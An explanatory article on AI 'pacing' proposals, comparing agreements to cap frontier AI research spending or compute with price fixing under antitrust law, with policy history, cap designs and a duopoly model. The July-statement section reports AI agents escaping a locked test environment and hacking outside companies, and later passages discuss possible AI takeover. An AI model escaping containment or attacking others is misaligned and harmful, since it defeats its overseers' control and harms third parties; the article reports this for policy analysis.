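# Limits on AI research spending compared with price fixing: economic effects and antitrust assessment

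## Price fixing, research limits and the 2026 slowdown debate

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids rival companies from agreeing on prices. It also covers many other agreements that let rivals avoid competing. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development of the most capable models. Some proposals for doing this would limit only the money or compute (computing power from specialised chips) that companies use for research, leaving each company free to set its prices and serve its customers. Such a limit might harm customers in much the same way as price fixing, or it might hardly harm them at all.

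In a hypothetical case, four frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached) each spend $10 billion a year on capabilities research. This covers the experiments and training meant to make models more capable, but not safety research or serving customers. The four agree to cut this spending to $5 billion each from next year. They agree on nothing else, so each still decides alone what to charge for a subscription, whom to sell to and how many chips to set aside for its users.

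The agreement does not fix prices in the ordinary sense, since any of the four companies could halve its prices tomorrow without breaking it. It also frees up a combined $20 billion a year, and if the companies spent some of that on chips for serving customers, the extra capacity would tend to push prices down.

But people who pay for AI pay largely for quality, and next year's quality depends on this year's research. Suppose a $20 subscription would buy 100 finished tasks a month next year with research at full speed, but only 80 under the agreement. The list price would be the same, but each task would cost 25 cents instead of 20, just as it would if a cartel kept the better model and raised the subscription to $25. The agreement could also keep list prices higher, because a developer that expects no rival to release a much better model has less reason to cut the price of its current one.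 It is unclear how large these effects would be. If the four developers had been running much the same experiments in parallel, half the money might produce well over half the progress.

### Agreements on price, output and research

Price fixing is an agreement between competitors on the prices they charge, on part of those prices, or on a formula for setting them. It includes agreements on a minimum price, a surcharge or a limit on discounts, and the agreement need not be written. Under the per se rule, US courts condemn such agreements without examining their effects or the reasons for them.

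An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to produce or sell less than they otherwise would. If four steel mills that together sell 100 tonnes a day agree to sell 80, buyers bid against one another for the smaller supply and the price rises, even though the mills never discussed price. Conversely, a cartel that fixes a high price sells less. Courts therefore generally treat a bare agreement to cut output like a bare agreement on price.

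Agreements that limit research are less familiar. Competitors might agree on how much to spend, which lines of work to avoid, or how soon to bring a result to market. The four developers have agreed to cap their research spending, and whether this also restricts output depends on what counts as an AI developer's output. If it is the answers that models give customers today, the cap doesn't reduce output and may even increase it. But the developers look a lot like the mills if their output is new models.

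A research cap differs from the kinds of cooperation that writers on AI safety have usually defended. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses joint safety testing, information sharing and the pooling of resources, and warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter such work even when it is demonstrably beneficial. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, proposes a remedy that needs no new statute: federal agencies could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, the US test that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. That would help companies that want to test each other's models. It would do less for the four developers, because their agreement reduces capabilities research without adding any safety research, and any gain in safety depends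 on what they do with the time.

### Who enforces competition law

In the United States, four kinds of enforcer could act against the developers. The Justice Department can sue, and it is the only federal body that can bring criminal charges; executives have gone to prison for fixing prices. The Federal Trade Commission brings civil cases against "unfair methods of competition", which include anything forbidden by the Sherman Act of 1890, the main antitrust statute. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents under federal or state law. Private plaintiffs can ask a court to stop the conduct and can claim three times the loss they prove.

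Even if a developer persuaded federal officials that its motives were good, private plaintiffs such as its subscribers could still sue it. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026.

In the European Union the main enforcer is the European Commission, which works alongside national competition authorities and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. The United Kingdom's equivalent, the Competition and Markets Authority, can impose fines up to the same limit. Since the large developers sell in all three places, all of these bodies could investigate a single agreement at once, and approval from one would not bind the rest.

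### One company, several companies or a government

A research limit can come about in three ways. Customers may find them hard to tell apart, because under each one a model due next spring arrives in the autumn instead, but courts treat them differently.

A company may decide on its own to slow its research, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act and its European and British counterparts apply only to agreements. OpenAI, for example, said in August 2026 that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Separate rules restrain dominant companies from acting alone in certain ways, but they mostly concern conduct that excludes rivals, and a leader that does less research makes it easier for rivals to compete.

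Competitors may agree, as the four developers did. This is the case that competition law exists to catch.

A government may instead impose the limit. Washington did something similar in the summer of 2026, though it restricted the release of models and not research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went out of service for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the general launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access. Each company was following an official decision that required no agreement between them and that neither could have avoided by refusing to agree.

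Real events tend to fall between these cases. A Lawfare article on coordinated pauses quotes a leading developer's statement that it expects it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that publishes such a condition is still acting alone. If its rivals then announce that they accept and all of them slow down, a court may well treat the exchange as an agreement, even if the executives never met. The article describes a coordinated pause as showing the antitrust problem "in its sharpest form". If officials host the talks or welcome the result but do not order it, the agreement is still the companies' own.

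### The July statement

Until the summer of 2026, this was mostly a subject for law journals. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In the statement and the debate that followed, pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

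The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...", meaning development increasingly carried out by AI systems. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, rather than pause immediately.

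The signatories drew more attention than the request. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day, all at companies building frontier models. A copy of the list saved that day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of them signed anonymously. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's co-founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic then endorsed the statement as a company, in a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped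 shape the wording.

Asking a government to build tools raises almost no concern under competition law, but the signatories' reason for asking deserves more notice. They wrote that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. A single developer does better commercially by continuing at full speed whatever its rivals do, because it pulls ahead if they slow down and at least keeps up if they race. Every developer reasons the same way, so all of them race, although each might prefer that all of them went slower.

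This is a good argument for coordination, but if a developer that slows down loses business, then developers compete partly on the speed of their research. An agreement to slow down is then an agreement to compete less. A price cartel has the same structure. Each member would gain by undercutting the others, so the cartel needs a commitment and some way to catch cheats, which is more or less what advocates of pacing want. Participants in a pacing agreement hope to achieve safety, while cartel members hope to profit, but it is harder to say how much that difference counts in court.

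### Amodei's essay and the replies

By early September, senior people at OpenAI were saying publicly that the pace of scaling could not continue. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

On 12 September Amodei published a plan, giving two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. The second is that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, if more capable and no better behaved, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would allow enough work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers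 intend) to greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Under "embedded evaluators", each developer gives outside inspectors employee-level access so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever others did. Under "democratic coordination", developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Under "global coordination", democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

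Only democratic coordination directly raises the question of the four developers, and Amodei's summary of it does not specify the instrument. Companies could limit the rate of progress by capping research spending or compute, or by imposing a compulsory wait between models. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In Stan's account of the essay, government mediation would help, and certain conversations about safety would require a narrow antitrust waiver. The four developers would need much more than a waiver for conversations, because they have already agreed on a figure.

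In the essay, Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This appeals to safety researchers because developers would no longer fall behind by being careful. An antitrust enforcer, however, would see rivals relieving one another of the pressure to improve their products.

Musk and Altman both backed Amodei's call within hours. "Dario is right," wrote Musk, whose company, as Berkowitz notes, sells Anthropic a good deal of data-centre capacity. Altman's post, quoted in full in Wheatley (2026), *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, began "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The position of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less clear. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*,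 a hostile blog post, lists him among those who agreed that day but gives no quotation. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) summarises his earlier, separate proposal of 14 July for an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release.

These posts alone commit nobody to much. Musk endorsed an opinion, while Altman endorsed a goal and one measure, the evaluators, that each company can adopt without the others. Neither mentioned a budget or a quantity of compute. But according to Stan, Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That description would fit either work on shared safety tests or talks about a limit on research.

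Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached both lawmakers and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and that the Trump administration dismissed the bid as "moat-digging". Critics had already made the same complaint about Amodei's essay. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that it would concentrate economic power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and that every part of the plan would benefit the company. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them.

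That objection is more about who should set a limit than whether there should be one, and Amodei has since moved some way towards it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself as one of them.

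## How a limit on AI research spending would work

A cap on research spending requires a way to measure it, and outsiders have little information. AI developers rarely disclose exact costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. It cites an outside estimate of about $390 million for training xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025. The estimate includes energy and wear on the hardware during training, but excludes staff, data and earlier experiments.

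Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave an earlier estimate for a whole company, putting OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion and its growth at about 2.2 times a year. Neither figure separates research from serving customers. The percentages cited in the debate about pacing come from worked examples, and a real developer's split could be quite different. The split matters in practice because an agreement among the four developers to cut research spending from $10 billion to $5 billion means little unless all four count the same things as research.

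### Larsen and Dean's proposal

Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026) that pacing had become a popular idea although "no one knows what that means". The same week, Larsen and Dean, writing for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, offered a concrete version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Under their plan, developers would first publish regular, audited reports of how they divide their compute among research, customers and other uses (verified compute allocation disclosures). They would then move compute away from capabilities research.

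The company first logs every job that runs on its chips in one database, with the type of chip, the hours and the person or account responsible. For some jobs, it also records the model, the data and whether the results feed into training. If an AI agent started the job, the record identifies that agent.

Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and estimates how much of its compute sat idle. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly to include training, experiments on algorithms and data, the production of training data, and any AI agents that the company runs internally for these purposes. They also include safety work if it makes models more capable.

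The company then publishes the split. In the website version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing it every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those the company did not class as capabilities research. They propose publishing first in the safety framework that developers release under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later through a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. Rivals would also read the figures, which raises a separate question about collusion.

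Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this task into two parts. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see follows the reported split, and that the company has no other compute. The second part is harder. Lifland argues that almost every other form of pacing needs the same records, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break a rule about training or deployment.

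Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows.

With the records in place, the company can cut the share of compute that goes to research. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Safety and other non-capabilities research and the classifiers that detect misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. Another 7% stays idle. About seven-tenths of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to serving customers, and prices might fall as a result. A cap on research would not by itself produce this outcome, because a company could instead rent the spare chips to someone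 else or buy fewer the following year.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and have little confidence in any single detail of the plan. They also say the plan depends on companies being unable to get large capability gains from internal compute that they have classed as something else. The size of the cut would depend on how much of its compute each company now uses for capabilities research, which nobody outside the companies knows. Under a 15% cap, a developer that now uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research would have to cut that research compute by about three-quarters, while one that uses 30% would have to cut it by half.

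Even if the estimate is right, Larsen and Dean think one year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use that year to set up something more durable.

### How much a cut slows research

A cut of three-quarters that buys only a year may seem a poor return. Part of the explanation is that research speed does not rise or fall in proportion to compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

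software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If the four developers halve their research compute and keep the same researchers, progress falls to 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its former speed. If they also halve labour, progress falls by half, because the two exponents add up to one. The choice between a cap on money and a cap on chips can therefore matter a good deal, since a cap on money also limits spending on salaries.

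However, the labour term includes AI agents, which also run on chips. A compute cap that covers them reduces both terms, so the slowdown is larger than in the first calculation.

The exponents are a modelling choice, but other estimates suggest similar diminishing returns. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives a little under 1.8 if both have the same labour.

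METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli replies that a company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's contribution below half. If that is correct, limits on research compute would slow developers more than METR's figure implies.

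### What each kind of limit leaves free

Larsen and Dean cap a share of compute, but other designs restrict other things.

| Limit | What it restricts | What the company may still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cap in dollars | Total spending on capabilities research | How to divide the money between staff, data and chips |
| Cap in chip-hours | Computing time for capabilities research | Salaries, hiring and spending on data |
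| Cap as a share of compute | Research relative to the company's other uses | The total amount of compute, and so the absolute amount of research |
| Ceiling on one training run | Operations used to train any single model | Experiments, the number of runs and the total budget |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to help build its successors | Budgets, compute, training and sales of the new model |

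All five leave prices alone, at least formally.

The four developers set the limit in dollars, which an auditor can check against ordinary accounts. But a company that owns its data centres has to put a price on the chip time it supplies to itself, and a low price would understate its research spending. A dollar limit also allows more computing as chip time gets cheaper. If the price of an hour of chip time fell by 20%, the same budget would buy 25% more hours.

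A cap measured in chip-hours avoids both problems if an hour on a faster chip counts for more. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on total research compute as the first of several layers. It finds significant drawbacks in more familiar alternatives, including taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training.

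A share cap allows a company to do more research as its total computing grows. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips cuts the number it uses for research from 64,000 to 15,000. If its stock grew by a factor of 2.2 each year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, a 15% cap would allow 33,000 research chips after one year and about 73,000 after two. By then the company would be doing more research computing than before the cap, although far less than it could have done without one. Epoch AI expects growth to slow as projects get larger, which would delay that point. But a share cap would still reward a company for expanding the rest of its business, because each extra chip for customers permits a little more research.

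In August the AI Futures Project had suggested, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that the US government require each developer to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, a third of what Larsen and Dean would allow. A company can obey a ceiling on research by leaving chips idle, but it can meet a 70% minimum only by finding enough customers or owning fewer chips.

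Lifland and colleagues described three other options. An emergency pause would amount to a customer floor of 100%. A nine-month lag would bar AI models from helping with AI research until nine months after their training ended. Under a risk ceiling, outside assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

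They consider the risk ceiling the best of these options if a government could run it well, because it would slow a company only where slowing reduces the danger. A fixed share of compute is cruder. By their account, it adds most of its extra time early, at fairly low levels of capability. They would rather have that time later, when systems would be more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. However, a fixed share applies to every company alike, so a hostile government would find it harder to use against a particular company.

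### Waiting periods and Anthropic's own measures

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The November essay's principles for legislation include a speed limit in the form of a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a qualified agency could extend this period substantially. The other principles are risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and pacing more generally.

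Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for capabilities research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents the gap between this period and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure. Anthropic may lengthen the period later.

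*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company has also halted general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for misuse. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, which dozens of others had already joined. These moves reduce the labour term in Tadepalli's formula.

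Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. The two judgements can both be right. A competitor can win customers in six weeks, but capabilities are set back by less than that because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and the postponed run will start with better methods.

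According to the same model, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. If a law covered only "significantly greater" capabilities, a developer might improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait.

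Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of models would gain 84 days before Anthropic lost control. Häggström finds this hopelessly short, even assuming for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the waits. But if Anthropic alone waited longer, it would lose more ground to its rivals, which is why Amodei wants the 60 to 90 days required by law.

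Compared with a research cap, a waiting period slows a developer less at first and more later. When a new model is only slightly better than the last one, going two weeks without it barely slows research. Once models do most of the research, each week without the newest one slows it more. Lifland and Dean (2026) compare the two policies in a LessWrong post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They rate caps as similar or slightly better, and would ideally use both, with the cap providing an immediate slowdown and the waiting period providing longer-term benefits. Lifland interprets Amodei's essay to mean that Amodei has more faith in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds before safety has kept up.

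### Safety work that raises capabilities

Every cap on research has to distinguish capabilities work from safety work, but much work is both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful to paying customers. If such work is exempt, a developer can continue much of its ordinary research by labelling it as safety work. If it counts towards the cap, the cap also limits the safety research that pacing is supposed to make time for.

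In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, though they worry little about work that uses hardly any compute. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does, because it would leave no compute for safety and because they want outsiders to keep their access to the models.

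Lifland and colleagues try to avoid having to draw a line between safety and capabilities research by making companies publish the code and results of their safety compute. A developer that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of the work and share the gains with all its competitors. They would start with a minimum safety share of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked. Even then, they assume that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly, which would double the effective research allowance from 5% to 10%. Developers may also keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, and would then learn less from those experiments about the models they sell.

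It is also unclear whether the compute for safety should come from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that splits its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from customers makes their service worse now but doesn't change when future models arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays those models, which gives safety work more time but makes customers wait longer for the improvements. Which option harms customers less depends on how much they would gain from the new models.

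In Gan's main case, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and shifting compute from customers to safety research early on lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capabilities research, lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, especially how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Still, they weaken the idea that a research cap is the natural way to free up compute for safety, since a developer could put more compute into safety without any agreement to limit its research.

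### Outside suppliers and better algorithms

A company that reaches its limit may look for other ways to do research. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about companies using outside compute and mislabeling capabilities work, because a company could do either without telling an outright lie. They propose that each company state explicitly in its disclosures that it does neither.

A dollar cap covers purchases better, since a contractor's invoice counts as spending wherever the chips are, but it is worse at covering affiliates and partners, whose research may not appear in the company's budget. Waiting periods have a similar gap because, as Lifland points out, a developer could do its research with models already sold to the public, including a rival's. To close such gaps, the rules would have to cover work done at other companies, and auditors would need access to suppliers that never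 agreed to any limit.

Better algorithms are a more basic problem than evasion, because they weaken the limit even if everyone complies. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, so each year developers need about 3.5 times less training compute for the same result. At that rate, after two years a training run at a fixed ceiling would achieve what had required about 12 times as much compute at the start.

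A ceiling of 10^26 operations, for example, would restrict developers less each year. A company whose training runs all stayed below it could keep releasing better models.

Lifland calls the result of delaying only training runs a "software overhang". Researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, so capabilities may jump when the runs resume. Others may also copy or steal the methods in the meantime.

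This weakness applies mainly to ceilings on training runs. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so a cap on all research compute also slows their discovery. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives that the length of task an AI system can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of task length. The derivation relies on the period from 2019 to 2025, when both grew steadily, and the additional experimental evidence for it is limited.

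Even a fixed cap on all research compute weakens over time, because better methods and better AI agents get more out of each experiment. To hold progress at a chosen speed, someone would have to keep lowering the cap. If the four developers had set it themselves, they would have to meet repeatedly to decide how much research each may do.

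## What each restriction does to prices, output and quality

A developer under a research cap can still set its own prices, but the cap can affect which price is most profitable. That price depends on the developer's costs and on how good its rivals' products are, and research changes both. A model with only two firms shows how a cap can raise prices without any agreement on prices, and under what conditions it would not.

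### Two firms that choose research and then output

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) sets out the standard model. Two firms sell the same product. Each first decides how much research to do, and research lowers the cost of making each unit. Once both firms know each other's costs, each decides how much to sell.

Some round numbers make the model easy to check. The price is 120 minus the firms' combined output. A firm that does x units of research can make its product for 20 − x a unit, and the research costs it 2x², so each extra unit of research costs more than the one before. If the firms sell q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns

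(120 − q₁ − q₂ − (20 − x₁)) × q₁ − 2x₁².

Once the research is done, each firm picks the output that earns it most given what the other sells, which works out at

q₁ = (100 + 2x₁ − x₂) / 3.

Firm 1 sells more if it does more research, and less if firm 2 does more. Its margin on each unit equals q₁ in this example, so its profit is q₁² − 2x₁². One more unit of research raises q₁ by two-thirds of a unit, which adds 4q₁/3 to the firm's earnings from sales, and costs 4x₁. The firm therefore adds research until q₁ = 3x₁. If both firms do this, (100 + x)/3 = 3x, so x = 12.5.

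At that level, a unit costs 7.5 to make, each firm sells 37.5 units and the price is 45. Each firm earns 1,406 from sales after production costs and spends 312.5 on research, which leaves a profit of 1,094. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, is 2,813.

If the firms agree to limit their research to 5 but still compete for sales, a unit costs 15 to make, each firm sells 35 units and the price is 50. If they instead leave research at 12.5 and fix the price, they earn the most by selling a total of 56.25 units at 63.75 each.

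| | Research per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Surplus plus both profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free competition | 12.5 | 45 | 1,094 | 2,813 | 5,000 |
| Research capped at 5 | 5 | 50 | 1,175 | 2,450 | 4,800 |
| Price cartel, same research | 12.5 | 63.75 | 1,270 | 1,582 | 4,121 |

Customers lose under the cap even though each firm sets its own output and the firms haven't discussed price. They lose about 363, roughly 30% of their loss under the price cartel.

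The cartel raises profits by widening the margin on each unit from 37.5 to 56.25. Under the cap on research spending, the margin narrows to 35 and each firm earns 181 less from its sales. Profits still rise, but only because each firm saves 262.5 on research.

A cap at 5 is severe, since it cuts research spending by 84%. If the firms halved their budgets, as the four developers did, research would fall only to 8.8, because the last units of research are the most expensive. The price would rise to 47.4, about 5% above its competitive level, compared with 42% above it under the cartel.

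### What firms would agree if they cared only about profit

If each firm does x units of research, each earns ((100 + x)/3)² − 2x². Profit is highest when x is about 5.9, less than half the research each firm does under free competition. Each firm then earns 1,176, only slightly more than the 1,175 it earns under a cap of 5. With no research at all, each would earn 1,111, which is still more than the 1,094 it earns under free competition.

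Two firms setting their research budgets together would spend less than if each decided alone, because much of the gain from one firm's research comes out of the other's sales. A firm deciding alone counts those sales as a gain, but they cancel out when the firms decide together. A group of developers might therefore cap their research because they fear an AI catastrophe, or because research is an expensive way to take customers from each other, and might choose much the same cap in either case. The existence of a cap doesn't prove or disprove a safety motive. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, observes that a coordinated slowdown could relieve some of the financial pressure on developers, but that no public evidence shows cost pressure lay behind the calls for one.

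Each firm has an incentive to break the agreement. If one firm keeps its research at the agreed level of 5 and the other secretly chooses its most profitable level, about 13.6, the firm that cheats earns 1,289 and the other earns 983.

### When research spills over to rivals

So far each firm has kept its discoveries to itself. A spillover is the share of one company's research gain that its rivals obtain without paying for it. If β stands for that share, firm 1's unit cost becomes 20 − x₁ − βx₂, and its output becomes

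q₁ = (100 + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂) / 3.

Firm 2's research now helps firm 1 by lowering firm 1's costs and hurts it by making firm 2 a stronger competitor. The help outweighs the harm if β is above one half (2β − 1 > 0). Each firm then wants the other to do more research, and firms that decide together do more than firms that decide alone. If β is below one half, each firm wants the other to do less.

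| Spillover (β) | Research per firm, decided separately | Research per firm, decided jointly | Price, decided separately | Price, decided jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| 0.3 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.7 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 44.0 | 40.6 |

With these numbers, the example fails when β exceeds about 0.73, because the jointly chosen research would push unit costs below zero, but the threshold of one half stays the same with four firms. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009), a survey of agreements that cover some forms of competition and leave others open, reports that the main results hold for larger industries with more general costs and demand.

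When spillovers are high (β = 0.7), limiting research to 5 raises the price from 44 to 47.7 and lowers each firm's profit from 1,308 to 1,258. Companies that agreed to this cap would be giving up profit, which would make a safety motive more believable. A cap of 5 is unprofitable once β reaches about 0.29, though a milder cap would still be profitable up to a β of one half.

High spillovers are also the main economic reason for letting competitors cooperate on research. When a company can't keep its discoveries to itself, it does too little research, and an agreement can correct this. Steen and Sørgard describe work by Kamien and colleagues in which firms typically do the most research when they share results and set budgets jointly, and the least when they share results but set budgets separately, because each waits for the others to pay. A research cap without sharing reduces research even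 where spillovers already make it too low, so the usual case for joint research does very little to justify such a cap.

### How much AI developers learn from one another

Nobody has measured β for frontier AI, but the ways companies learn from each other's research are familiar. They can train a model on the outputs of a better one (distillation), hire each other's staff, and read each other's papers.

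In an erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) list three influences on the size of spillovers. General research leaks more than applied development work, standardised products make it easier to use a rival's results, and members of a research agreement learn more from each other than outsiders do. This suggests, for example, that a new training method would spread more easily than the engineering that makes a particular data centre run well.

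Published methods spread between developers. Barnett (2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and an outsider could hardly have compiled such a list if developers kept their methods secret. There is less evidence that AI knowledge spreads when staff change firms. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) cites a long line of research on how employees carry technical knowledge between firms, and sets out the hypothesis that one firm's AI investment raises productivity at others in the same way.

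The most concrete evidence is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a later measurement of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that uses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen.

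These gaps give a very rough estimate of the spillover, β. Suppose a new method is valuable for a year before something better replaces it. If rivals get it after four months, they can use it for two-thirds of that year, so β is about 0.67. A delay of six to seven months gives a β a little under one half, and a delay of eight to ten months gives one between 0.17 and 0.33. The available estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold.

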